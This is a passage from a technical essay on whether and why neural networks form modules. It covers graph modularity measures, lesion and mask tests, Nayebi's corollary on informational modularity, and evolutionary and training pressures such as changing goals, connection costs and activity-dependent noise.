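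Researchers usually have to search for a way to divide the network, and the search can find apparent modules in noise. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that even random graphs have modularity. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) suggests as a rule of thumb that a *Q* of about 0.3 or more indicates real communities, but a baseline matched to the network is safer. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, divided the shuffled networks in the same way and compared their scores with the original network's. If training made a network more modular, but no more modular than its shuffled versions, the distribution of weights would explain the change.

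A more recent method, from *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), also estimates the number of modules. It uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. A graph in *k* disconnected pieces has *k* eigenvalues equal to zero, and weak links between the pieces raise all but one of them slightly. The number of eigenvalues below the largest gap therefore gives the number of modules. For the two loosely joined groups, the three smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.11 and 1.08, which indicates two modules. For the fully linked graph, the two smallest are 0 and 1.14, which indicates one.

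### What the graph leaves out

These scores suit questions about wiring, such as whether a penalty on connections has produced separate groups. They are less reliable evidence of what the groups do, because a neural network is more than a weighted graph.

Some units output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph, and possibly its modules, but not the network's behaviour. Connections can also cancel out. If two units in one group always have the same activity and connect to a unit in another group with weights of +1 and −1, they have no combined effect on it. Filan and colleagues used the absolute values of the weights, as is common, so their graph would still show two strong links between the groups.

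The choice of nodes also affects which communities are found. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph from the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2, which move information between positions in a text. It links heads by the communication channels it detects between them and finds five communities with a *Q* of 0.283. A graph of the same model's individual units would have different links and could have quite different communities.

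Béna and Goodman tested whether subnetworks with separate wiring do separate jobs. They built two densely connected subnetworks of 100 units each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise, so the subnetworks only needed to exchange one bit. At a *Q* of 0.35, with about 1,800 connections in each direction between the subnetworks, they found little or no specialisation. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only once *Q* exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 100 connections each way. A network's wiring can therefore look strongly modular while both halves take part in both jobs.

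One way to find modules is to link units whose activities are correlated. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly looks for groups of units that are active together on particular groups of inputs, and scores how well each group's activity indicates a labelled function. But parts that never communicate can be correlated because they see the same input. For example, two disconnected networks that both store the corridor light share a full bit of information about the cue. To show that one part influences another, an experimenter has to change the first part's activity while holding the input fixed, and see whether the second part's activity changes.

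In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) consider both wiring and activity. They found that the standard search for a high *Q* worked poorly on layered policy networks, where each input connects to many units. It tended to produce groups that spanned too few layers. Their isolation score is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it, averaged over modules. Each of the two loosely joined groups scores 6/7, or about 0.86, and each half of the fully linked graph scores 6/22, or about 0.27. A network treated as a single module would otherwise score 1, so they set its score to zero. They also measure how closely a division based on weights agrees with one based on correlated activity. Agreement makes it more plausible that the wiring reflects function, although a shared input can still distort the correlations.

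### Removing parts of the network

Lesioning a part is a more direct way to test whether it does a job, because that is a question about cause. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed groups of units from image classifiers and measured the drop in accuracy. Since removing many units usually does some harm, they compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They also measured whether the harm was concentrated in particular classes of image. They describe these tests as a way to screen for groups worth studying, because the tests do not identify what job a group does.

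A lesion can harm a task indirectly. Removing the units that make the corridor agent walk forward will stop it from reaching the junction, so its success rate will fall to zero even if it still remembers the cue. A double dissociation is better evidence because it shows that each lesion spares something the other harms. Even then, the result can depend on the measurement. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports lesions in a language model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Of six families of experts chosen in advance, only the one for Arabic qualified as a module in every test that could have detected one. For the others, the result changed with the texts, the metric or the statistical treatment.

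Learned masks reverse the procedure by searching for the smallest part that can do a job. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask that either kept or removed each one. The training rewarded performance on a single subtask and penalised keeping weights, so the mask kept only those the subtask needed. Masks are well suited to testing whether two tasks share weights, because inverting a mask removes exactly the weights one task needs and shows whether the other can do without them. They apply to weights rather than units because a unit can simply pass along signals for several computations.

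However, training a mask can create a function instead of finding one, since a suitable mask can make even a random network perform well. Béna and Goodman therefore checked that their masks worked much better on trained networks. They had a similar problem when they retrained a subnetwork's output connections to see which digit it could recognise. This worked well even when the recurrent weights were random, much as probes can succeed on untrained memories. To measure what the subnetwork had learned, they had to pass the signal through a bottleneck of five units.

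Another approach doesn't require the researcher to choose the jobs in advance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component is as simple as possible, and any one input needs as few of them as possible. A single weight can be split between components, so a component need not be a group of units or even of whole weights. The method used a lot of memory and required a guess at how many components would be active at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) was designed to avoid both problems, and builds components from smaller pieces of each weight matrix.

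*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a stricter test. For a given input, the network must produce the same output with any subset of components that includes the important ones. This test can detect two components that were wrongly judged unimportant because their effects cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

### Copies, shared parts and layers

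Two identical copies of a circuit can count as two modules or none, depending on how the network uses them. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, keeping the last two digits of each sum. In a recurrent network, a mask trained on the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the second, which is chance. The inverted mask gave 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The network had learned addition twice and had two functional modules by the lesion criterion, but someone who regards addition as a single job would say it had failed to form a reusable module.

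Suppose that two copies store the same corridor light and that either can control the turn on its own. Removing one copy has no effect, so tests that remove one group at a time find no module. A mask keeps whichever copy the search settles on, and the network still performs perfectly with the mask inverted because the other copy remains. Success falls to chance only when both copies are removed together. The wiring can show two clear groups, but a graph of correlated activity would merge them.

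A part that serves every task causes the opposite problem. If both corridor cues are visual, the agent may process them with the same early circuit, and removing it would harm performance at both junctions. The circuit is not a functional module if the jobs are "first junction" and "second junction", but it may be one if the job is "detect lights", in which case removing it should spare tasks that depend on sound. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some brain regions likewise serve many functions, so assigning them a single function does not describe their role. Csordás and colleagues count reuse as an advantage of modular design, so a test based only on selective damage can miss the modules a designer would most want unless it includes tasks that do not need them.

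The layers of an ordinary feedforward network are not structural modules because, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) points out, units in the same layer have no direct connections to one another. Two fully connected layers of four units, treated as two groups, have a *Q* of −0.5. Layers are still parts in the plainer sense that a designer can set the size of each one separately, and they may perform successive stages of a computation. But removing one usually harms every task because all the information has to pass through it. The division into layers is also built in, so Hod and colleagues compared each group of units with random groups from the same layer, which prevents the designer's division from counting as something the network learned.

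## Whether success at separate tasks makes modules necessary

Nayebi proves something close to the claim that an agent that does several separate jobs well must have a separate part for each one. The result is a corollary of the theorem that limits how much a low-regret agent can alias. It shows that the agent's memory must serve every job, but not that the memory has parts.

### A limit for each block of tests

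In a variant of the earlier corridor with two junctions, a light still indicates the first turn and a sound the second, but each cue is right only 90% of the time. The agent makes bets about both junctions. The bets about the first junction form one block of tests, and the bets about the second form another.

The corollary's premises are fairly mild. The blocks must not overlap, and each must make up some positive share *pᵢ* of the tests. The agent knows which test it faces, but it must use one memory for all of them. Each block also needs its own witnesses, which are tests in the block that call for opposite bets after two histories with the same current observation, with a margin of at least γ after each history. The regret *r* is averaged over the two histories in each pair as well as over the tests, so it may differ from the agent's regret on the episodes it normally meets.

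Let *Aᵢ* be the probability of harmful aliasing, as in the earlier bound, when the test comes from block *i*. Then

*Aᵢ* ≤ 2*r* / (*pᵢ* · *c*(γ))

To prove this, Nayebi applies the memory theorem inside the block, which shows that the block's own regret *rᵢ* is at least *Aᵢ* · *c*(γ)/2. The overall regret *r* is the sum of the blocks' regrets, each multiplied by the block's share *pᵢ*. No block has negative regret, so *pᵢrᵢ* can't exceed *r*, and *rᵢ* is at most *r*/*pᵢ*. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

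With cues that are right 90% of the time, the margin is 0.4 and *c* is 0.889. The table shows the limits for an agent with an overall regret of 0.004. The last column shows the overall regret of an agent that forgets the block's cue completely and makes no other mistakes.

| Block's share of the tests | Most aliasing the bound allows | Regret from forgetting the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.009 | 0.440 |
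| 50% | 0.018 | 0.222 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| 1% | 0.900 | 0.0044 |

If 99% of the bets concern the first junction, the agent must almost always remember the light. But it could confuse up to 90% of the pairs of histories that have opposite sounds, which is almost no constraint. This assumes that every pair has opposite sounds. If an evaluator pairs histories at random, only half of the pairs do, so a limit of 0.90 excludes nothing. The overall regret would have to be 0.0005 to bring the limit for the small block down to 0.11.

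An agent cannot reach all of these limits at once, because mistakes in every block count toward the same total regret. With 100 blocks of equal size, aliasing could be as high as 0.90 in any one block, but the average over all blocks can be at most 0.009. An agent that reached the limit in one block would therefore need zero aliasing in the other 99. This means an agent can score well overall while lacking one ability, but not while lacking many. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring regret separately in each block, which makes the division by *pᵢ* unnecessary.

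### Different arrangements of the same memory

Suppose an agent meets the bound easily because it remembers both cues perfectly. Its memory then has to distinguish four combinations of light and sound. The table shows three ways to do this with units that are either on (1) or off (0).

| Light, sound | One unit per cue | One unit per combination | Light, and whether the cues match |
|---|---|---|---|
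| Left, left | 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| Left, right | 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| Right, left | 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 |
| Right, right | 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 |

All three memories can answer every question about the light or the sound, but switching off single units affects them differently. With one unit per cue, it produces the double dissociation already described. With one unit per combination, losing any one unit leaves the agent guessing about both cues in a quarter of episodes, so its accuracy falls to 87.5% on both. Switching off more units also harms both equally. In the last arrangement, losing the "match" unit harms only the answers about the sound, while losing the "light" unit reduces accuracy on both cues to chance.

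If parts are groups of units, only the memory with one unit per cue has a separate part for each cue. The memory with one unit per combination still represents the cues along separate directions of activity. The total activity of its first two units minus that of its last two gives the light, and a different sum gives the sound.

The corollary gives no reason to prefer any of these arrangements, because its proof depends only on whether two histories have the same value in memory, and relabelling the values doesn't change that. Whether the memory has parts depends on how the network encodes those values.

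There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations of cues to the four states of two on-off units. Eight of them give each cue its own unit, and the other 16 use one unit to store a cue and the other to store whether the two cues match. With three cues and three units, only 48 of the 40,320 possible assignments give each cue its own unit. These counts show how much the requirement to remember the cues leaves undetermined. They are not the odds that a trained network will have separate units, because training does not choose among assignments at random.

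In *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, Soltanalian (2026) leaves the same choice open with a theory built on information rather than regret alone. The theory concerns how much information a system must retain when it learns its task only later. It reduces the evidence to a record of how much worse each action would be than the best one, for every permitted task. This record is enough for all later decisions, but Soltanalian notes that the choice among statistically equivalent descriptions depends on the application.

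### When two agents must have equivalent memories

Another of Nayebi's corollaries compares the memories of two agents, and it might seem to settle which arrangement they use. A history's decision profile lists which tests have "yes" as the best bet by a margin of at least γ, which have "no" as the best bet by at least that margin, and which are too close to call.

The corollary assumes that both agents can bring their regret as close to zero as we like on the same tests and pairs of histories. It also assumes that their memories are minimal, meaning that two histories with the same profile have the same value in memory. Whenever two histories have different profiles, some of these tests must call for opposite bets with a clear margin. Under these conditions, each agent's memory is a function of the other's.

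Minimality means that the profile determines the value in memory. Low regret and clear opposite bets together imply that the value also determines the profile, since an agent that stored the same value for two different profiles would make mistakes that raise its regret. Each memory therefore corresponds one to one with the profiles, so the two memories correspond one to one with each other.

The memory with one unit per cue and the memory with one unit per combination both satisfy this conclusion, since each has four values and the table above translates between them. But only the first has a separate unit for each cue. Two agents can therefore have equivalent memories in Nayebi's sense and still differ in whether their units form modules.

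The assumptions also exclude many successful agents. An agent that remembers the colour of the walls as well as the cues could have zero regret, but its memory would not be minimal, and no function of the memory of an agent that remembers only the cues could recover the wall colour. Kuo and colleagues' reward-trained networks distinguished histories that an ideal agent would merge, which suggests that such extra memory is common. In a blog post about the paper, Nayebi says the corollary guarantees an invertible mapping between any two agents whose regret vanishes on the same tasks, but this omits the condition that their memories be minimal.

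Replying to a reader of that post, Nayebi describes follow-up work that gives sufficient conditions for a closer match, in which two networks correspond unit by unit, apart from the order and scale of the units. The conditions go beyond performance because they concern regularities in the thresholds at each layer. If two networks match this closely, a group of units that does one job in one network should have a counterpart in the other. But two networks that mix all their jobs together could match just as closely.

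### Any division into blocks will do

The premises do not require blocks to group tests by natural kind, such as questions about lights and questions about sounds. In the corridor with a single junction, one block could contain the test "turn left, see the reward" and another the test "turn right, see the reward". The blocks do not overlap, each has a positive share, and each calls for opposite bets after a left cue and a right cue. The corollary therefore applies to both blocks, yet a single bit recording the side of the light is enough for both. One could even assign copies of the same test to two blocks by tossing a coin.

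The requirements of different blocks can also partly overlap. In the corridor with two junctions, a third block could contain the test "turn left at both junctions, see either two rewards or none". Its probability is 0.82 if the cues match and 0.18 if they differ, so there is a clear best bet in either case. An agent that remembers both cues can handle all three blocks with two bits. If success in each block required its own independent part, the agent would need three bits. The corollary holds for all three blocks, so it cannot imply that each has an independent part.

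The number of blocks therefore doesn't determine how much an agent has to remember. Three blocks about three unrelated cues would require three bits, although each question would be no harder than before. Soltanalian shows that two families of tasks can separate exactly the same pairs of worlds and contain equally difficult questions, yet require different amounts of information when some regret is allowed, because their tasks fit together differently.

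### What the result supports

Nayebi chose the phrase "informational modularity" carefully, limiting the corollary to what the agent needs to be able to distinguish, and the proof supports that. If one block of tasks depends on the sound and makes up a substantial share of the tests, an agent with low enough regret has to remember the sound, even if nobody built that distinction in. A sufficiently flexible decoder should be able to recover the distinction from the agent's memory, however the network encodes it.

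Nayebi makes a broader claim in the paper's discussion section, listing "modular decomposition" among the consequences of task demands and predicting that modular specialisation will appear across architectures as AI systems improve. Nayebi's blog post traces the idea to Wentworth's observation that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. The corollary supports "modular decomposition" if the term means only a list of the distinctions that each block needs, but not if it means that the network divides into parts that do different jobs.

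An agent could have informational modularity without any structural or functional modules. If it stored an unedited recording of everything it observed, its memory would keep every distinction that any block could need, so it would have informational modularity for every possible division of the tests. The corollary concerns only memory, not how the network turns memory into action, so one undivided circuit could handle the bets for every block.

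### Premises that would lead to separate parts

Distinctions imply separate parts only if there is a reason why some arrangements of the same information do better than others. Nayebi's setup provides no such reason. The memory can be any function of the history, the policy can be any function of the memory and the test, and the evaluation does not count how long the agent took to learn. Changing any of these assumptions could favour separate parts, depending on how it is changed.

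Limited resources are the most obvious candidate. A limit on the amount of information in memory favours only minimal memories. In one of Soltanalian's examples, the evidence reveals two independent fair bits, but every later task concerns only one of them, so a memory that also keeps the other wastes one bit. A limit on information would discourage this waste. It would not favour one unit per cue over one unit per combination, because relabelling a memory's values doesn't change how much information it holds.

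A limit on connections, by contrast, would favor one unit per cue if the network has a separate output for each cue and each output switches on when its total input passes a threshold. With two cues, one unit per cue requires only two connections to read the memory. With one unit per combination, each output has to collect signals from two units, so the network needs four connections. For ten cues, the two designs need 10 and 5,120 connections. But this argument assumes separate outputs. In Nayebi's bets, the agent gives every answer through the same yes-or-no report, so the network would also need some way to select the relevant cue.

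A restricted readout would also rule out some arrangements. Suppose again that each output can only compare a weighted sum of the units' activity with a threshold. If one unit stores the light and another stores whether the cues match, an output cannot recover the sound, because neither unit alone indicates which sound occurred. A single unit that stores the four combinations as four levels of activity also fails, because two thresholds divide its range into at most three regions. The restriction therefore requires the two cues to be stored along different directions of activity, but not in different units, since a memory with one unit per combination satisfies it. Requiring each output to read its own group of units would put the cues in different units, but the designer would then have built in much of the division.

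The agent might also need to relearn quickly. Suppose the light starts pointing away from the reward, while the sound keeps its old meaning. With one unit per cue, the network can adapt by reversing the effect of one unit on its choice at the first junction. A network with one unit per combination of cues has to learn the new rule separately for each combination. There are four combinations here, but there would be 1,024 with ten cues. An evaluation that counted mistakes soon after the change would favour the network with one unit per cue. But the advantage depends on which changes occur. If the meaning of the light changed only in episodes where the two cues matched, a unit that recorded the match would be useful.

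It is also unclear whether selection favours modules because they make adjustments smaller or because they make large changes safer. In a comment on Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Charlie Steiner objects that body plans may have become modular because this lets a small mutation make a big change that is not automatically harmful, such as adding an entire body segment. The essay gives the opposite reason, that modules hide details so that changes are smoother. On Steiner's account, selection would favour parts that a mutation can duplicate whole, which is a different requirement from keeping each job's adjustments separate.

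## Changing goals, connection costs and noise as causes of modules

Biologists were looking for the origin of modules long before AI researchers were. Wentworth gives examples of organisms dividing clearly into parts. Some protein subunits keep working when fused to other proteins, bacteria follow a different chemical if their receptor circuit is swapped for another, and altering particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. If good performance alone does not favour modules, some other pressure must favour them.

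Adaptability alone may not explain why modules evolve. A mutation that changes one part of a modular organism leaves the other parts working, so its descendants can adapt faster when the environment changes. But Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) explain in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that this advantage appears only in the long run, so selection for it is indirect and may be weak. Such selection also can't start the process, because an organism has no advantage until it is already modular enough to adapt faster.

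The leading hypothesis, according to Clune and colleagues, is still that modules evolve because environments change rapidly but keep posing the same subproblems in new combinations, which favours organisms that can adapt quickly. They also list alternatives. Mutations such as gene duplication may produce modular structures more often than other structures, or selection may favour traits that withstand disturbances. Modules may also be a side effect of reducing wiring, an idea that goes back to the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that he knew of simulations in which modules evolved but of no general theorem, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

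### Goals that share their subtasks

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns in the left half count as a left object, and a slightly different set in the right half counts as a right object. When the goal was always to report whether both objects were present ("left AND right"), the networks that evolved had no clear division into modules. Kashtan and Alon then alternated this goal with "left OR right" every few generations. They reported that the networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. After each switch, only the final part had to change.

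Switching between the goals changes many answers but very little of the computation. Suppose half of the patterns on each side contain an object. Then 128 of the 256 possible images have an object on exactly one side, and the correct answer for each of these changes with the goal. A network with one unit for each side can still adapt by changing one number. Suppose each unit outputs +1 for an object and −1 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" if the two outputs plus a constant add up to at least zero. The network computes "left AND right" if the constant is −1 and "left OR right" if it is 0. A network that doesn't detect objects on each side separately may have to change many of its weights.

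This argument depends on a definition of goals that vary in a modular way. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to AI safety research, proposed one. Under their definition, a change of goal is modular if some network that is good at the first goal can be made good at the second by changing the parameters of only one module. If that module has a tenth of the network's parameters, adapting to the new goal means searching a space with a tenth as many dimensions. The team accepted a reader's objection to this definition. A large network may need only 10% of its parameters for any given task, so it could switch between any two goals by changing only that 10%, and every change of goal would count as modular.

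It is also unclear how often natural environments change in this way. Clune and colleagues cite a finding that bacterial metabolic networks are more modular in species whose environments change more often, but note that such changes may be too rare, or of the wrong kind, to explain much of the modularity in nature.

In the retina experiment, the designers supplied a task with two separable halves and two goals that shared them, but the division inside the network evolved. The network saw every pixel of the image but had no input indicating which goal applied. Each time the goal changed, the population had to adapt by mutation, which created the pressure toward modules. If an extra input had indicated the current goal, one fixed network could have handled both.

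### A replication that mostly failed

The camp team, whose posts form a *Selection Theorems* sequence on modularity, tried to repeat the retina experiment with Wentworth as their mentor. Their networks evolved without modules whether the goal was fixed or alternating. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. The team had not tried to repeat a second experiment in the original paper, which used logic circuits. They had also used a simpler rule for choosing parents, because they thought a general effect should not depend on such details.

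The team suggested that alternating between the same two goals does not reward general adaptability. Some non-modular networks may need an even smaller change than a modular network to switch from "AND" to "OR". Repeating that switch many times would select for those networks, whereas modules would be more useful for changes the population had not met before. The team also acknowledged that their algorithm might have been unable to find modular networks.

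Clune and colleagues' results count against the first explanation. Their experiments used the same task and nearly the same mutations as Kashtan and Alon's, and alternating between the two goals produced modular networks. At the best switching rates, these networks were about as modular as those that evolved under a connection cost. If tuning to a repeated switch prevented modules from evolving, it should have done so here too.

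To rule out such tuning, the team suggested drawing each new goal from a large set that shared the same subtasks. A reader tried this with images of two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks always learned to output the sum *x* + *y*. Others learned *ax* + *by*, with new random values of *a* and *b* every ten passes through the data, and returned to the plain sum at the end. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed relative to the overall size of that activity. The activity should change less in a network with a separate part for each digit, because the part that handles the other digit is unaffected.

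The measure averaged about 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the varying goals, over roughly four runs each, which suggests that varying the goals had some effect. But every network had a layer of only two units just before its output, which already makes it more likely to summarise each digit in one number. The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure. Running Kashtan's original code, which he was willing to share, would test the 2005 result more directly.

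### When modules evolve but do not take over

Goals can also accumulate instead of alternating. In *Specialization can drive the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. A network had to settle into a target pattern of active genes after random errors flipped some genes' states. Later, it had to be able to settle into a second pattern as well. In their main example, with ten genes, the first five are in the same state in both patterns and the last five are reversed.

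Links between these two groups of genes tend to interfere with recovering the patterns. The first group is in the same state in both patterns, so it always pushes a gene in the second group in the same direction. Because that gene has to be on in one pattern and off in the other, the push helps recover only one of them. Links from the second group to the first cause a similar problem, since they carry a changing signal to genes that should stay the same. A network with fewer links between the groups should therefore recover its patterns more reliably.

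Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) found in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* that modular networks evolved in this model but remained a minority. Their first experiments used a standard algorithm that preserved the ten best networks in each generation and chose parents by contests among three candidates. Modularity fell when they added the second pattern and stayed below its earlier level. When they stopped preserving the best networks and chose parents in proportion to fitness, modularity rose instead.

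Stronger selection generally produced less modularity. The final modularity score, *Q*, averaged 0.37 with contests between two candidates and 0.28 with contests among ten. This suggests that the camp team's choice of a simpler parent-selection rule mattered more than they assumed. However, the models are different, and the team did try several rules.

Qin and colleagues then compared the fittest networks with the most modular ones. The fittest had an average *Q* of 0.17 and a fitness of 0.950, while the most modular had a *Q* of 0.50 and a fitness of 0.948. In a harder version with 15 genes and seven patterns, the fitness gap was larger (0.942 versus 0.910). On this evidence, selection would not have favored the modular networks.

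When Qin and colleagues took 40 of the fittest, least modular networks and deleted every link between the two groups of genes, 24 of them became fitter. One network's fitness rose from 0.9472 to 0.9502 after it lost a fifth of its links. Deleting the links one at a time often raised fitness steadily, and the model's mutations favoured such deletions, yet evolution did not produce these fitter networks. Because 24 of 40 is close to an even split, the result is weak evidence that division is better on average, but it shows that networks could often do without the links between groups.

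Qin and colleagues suspected that testing fitness on a new random sample of errors in each generation hid small improvements. However, a fixed sample produced lower fitness and probably less modularity. The fittest networks in those runs tended to be on plateaus, where a mutation could leave fitness unchanged, so selection had no fitness differences to act on.

This model also had more built in than the retina experiment. Its mutations tended to add links to genes with few incoming links and remove them from genes with many, with additions and removals equally likely at two incoming links out of a possible ten. Qin and colleagues also combined parent networks by cutting them along the boundary between the intended modules, which raised *Q* from 0.20 without recombination to 0.34. The random errors made the starting state uncertain, but separating the groups helped because the two patterns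 made conflicting demands on the links between the groups.

### Whether modular solutions are easier to find

Wentworth offers another reason to expect modules. Evolution and training proceed by small changes, so they can only find a good design if similar designs also work reasonably well. He calls such a design a broad peak. If a module has many internal parameters but affects the rest of the system through only a few signals, many changes to the parameters will leave those signals the same and so will not hurt performance.

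He supports this with a calculation in which performance depends on two parameters. Let *a* and *b* be the curvature of the peak in each parameter separately, and let *c* measure how much the effect of one parameter depends on the other. The usual measure of the peak's shape is the determinant *ab* − *c*², which is largest when *c* is zero. Wentworth concludes that the peak is broadest when the parameters do not interact.

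The calculation seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a larger determinant means a sharper peak. The area in which performance stays within a given distance of the best is proportional to 1/√(*ab* − *c*²). If *a* and *b* are both 1, raising *c* from 0 to 0.9 makes this area 2.3 times as large, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other. But interaction also raises the curvature in the steepest direction from 1 to 1.9, so Wentworth's conclusion could still hold for a search limited by its most sensitive direction.

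The argument about internal parameters does not depend on this calculation, but the argument is incomplete. Large undivided networks can also be changed in many ways without affecting performance, so one would have to show that modular networks can be changed in more ways. The camp team later said that modular solutions to the retina task seemed to be broader in simple networks, but they described the result only informally.

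### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether modules could evolve without a change of goal. They used the retina task with the fixed goal "left AND right" and ran simulated evolution 50 times under each of two conditions. Each run had 1,000 networks per generation and lasted 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection favoured accuracy alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. Accuracy mattered more, because the connection cost counted towards selection only 25% of the time.

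| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity to see why selection for accuracy alone had not produced modules. They found perfect networks at all levels of modularity, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not favor modular networks over undivided ones. Adding a connection cost does, because links between the left and right halves have a high connection cost and the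 task needs none until the final step.

The cost was built in, but it favored less wiring, not modularity itself. The layout of the retina could have predetermined the division, since the left pixels were close together and far from the right ones. But networks still reached a *Q* of 0.35 when the pixels' positions were shuffled, and a cost on the number of connections gave similar results to a cost on their length. Without a connection cost, making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one produced neither sparser nor more modular networks.

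A connection cost can raise structural modularity even when the task has no separate parts. Clune and colleagues tested networks on reporting whether any four of eight pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. Networks with a connection cost were again more modular than those without, though less so than on the original task. Modular wiring under a cost is therefore not enough to show that a network has divided its task into separate parts. Separation of the left and right inputs is better evidence.

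The last two rows of the table come from a separate test of adaptability. Clune and colleagues took 50 perfect networks from each condition, changed the goal once, and counted how many generations their descendants needed to become perfect again. Three generations is plausible for a network with one unit for each side, because a single mutation to the final unit's constant can make it perfect again. In these simulations, about one offspring in 48, or about 20 in a population of 1,000, would receive that mutation, though many of them would also have harmful mutations.

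This supports the idea that modules help with a new combination of familiar subtasks, even if they evolved for another reason. But the networks with a connection cost were also smaller, with fewer parameters to adjust, so the test does not isolate the effect of modularity. Clune and colleagues suggest that wiring costs could create the first modules, and that selection for adaptability could then strengthen them. Consistent with this, combining the cost with alternating goals produced more modularity than the cost alone.

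No information was hidden from these networks and their goal did not change while the modules evolved, so the modules came entirely from a limit on the network, the cost of connections. The same limit might also have helped in Qin and colleagues' model. Their search got stuck where deleting unnecessary links made no difference to performance, and a connection cost would still favour those deletions.

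### Connection costs in reinforcement learning

It was unclear whether this result would extend beyond evolution. Clune and colleagues note that penalizing long connections had made neural networks more modular in an earlier experiment, but that another researcher could not reproduce the effect with other learning algorithms. Soligo and colleagues have since found the effect in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

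Their agents moved around small grids to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, or to fetch one of two keys. Each unit in the policy network had a position, and the penalty for a connection of weight *w* and length *d* was proportional to

log((*d* − 0.95)|*w*| + 1)

Lengths ranged from 1 to about 1.41, so the penalty for a small weight was about nine times as large on the longest connection as on the shortest. Because of the logarithm, two equal weights add more to the penalty than one weight of twice the size, which favors a few strong connections. During training, the algorithm also swapped the positions of units when this reduced the penalty. Later, it removed the weakest connections and continued training without the penalty.

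The networks formed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, and a third for the extra direction in a three-dimensional version. Soligo and colleagues disabled the modules one at a time to test what each did. In one network, disabling the vertical module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module lowered the agent's success rate but did not increase the proportion of moves that ended in failure, so the other modules could still produce sensible moves.

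The division into modules also depended on the task. In the key task, both modules kept using the identity of the target key however strong the penalty was, because neither could choose a direction without it. When Soligo and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Pong, in which the paddle moves along only one line, the network formed a single module.

By the time modules emerged, the average return had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. Pruning removed about 90% or more of the parameters. As the connection penalty grew stronger, the networks in the obstacle tasks increasingly ignored the obstacles and used only the position of the goal. Beyond a certain strength, performance collapsed and the networks stopped being sparse. The penalty applies to all connections, including those the agent needs, so a stronger penalty does not always produce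 better modules.

Soligo and colleagues built in the penalty, the positions and the swapping, and the modules were less distinct when they removed either the swapping or the effect of distance. They also gave each agent the coordinates of every object relative to itself, so its inputs already separated horizontal from vertical information. An agent that saw only an image would have to work out this separation first. The agents did not need memory because they could see everything relevant to their next move, so the experiment does not show whether a connection cost would also divide a memory into modules.

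### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside a network can have a similar effect. In the brain, a neuron's firing tends to vary more when it fires faster. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* examines what happens when artificial units have this property.

Suppose unit *j* has activity *hⱼ*, and its output contains random noise *ηⱼ* with mean zero and variance σ²|*hⱼ*|^α. If α is 0, the amount of noise is constant. If α is 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in a Poisson process, and if α is 2, it grows with the square of activity. Let *Wᵢⱼ* be the weight from unit *j* to output *i*. The noise then changes output *i* by Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼηⱼ*. Because the noise in different units is independent, the variances add up, and the expected squared error over all outputs is

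σ² Σᵢⱼ *Wᵢⱼ*² |*hⱼ*|^α

Training can reduce this error by making a unit less active or by reducing its outgoing weights. The weighted-activity penalty can produce the same effect without noise by adding the sum to the training objective, with one term for each layer.

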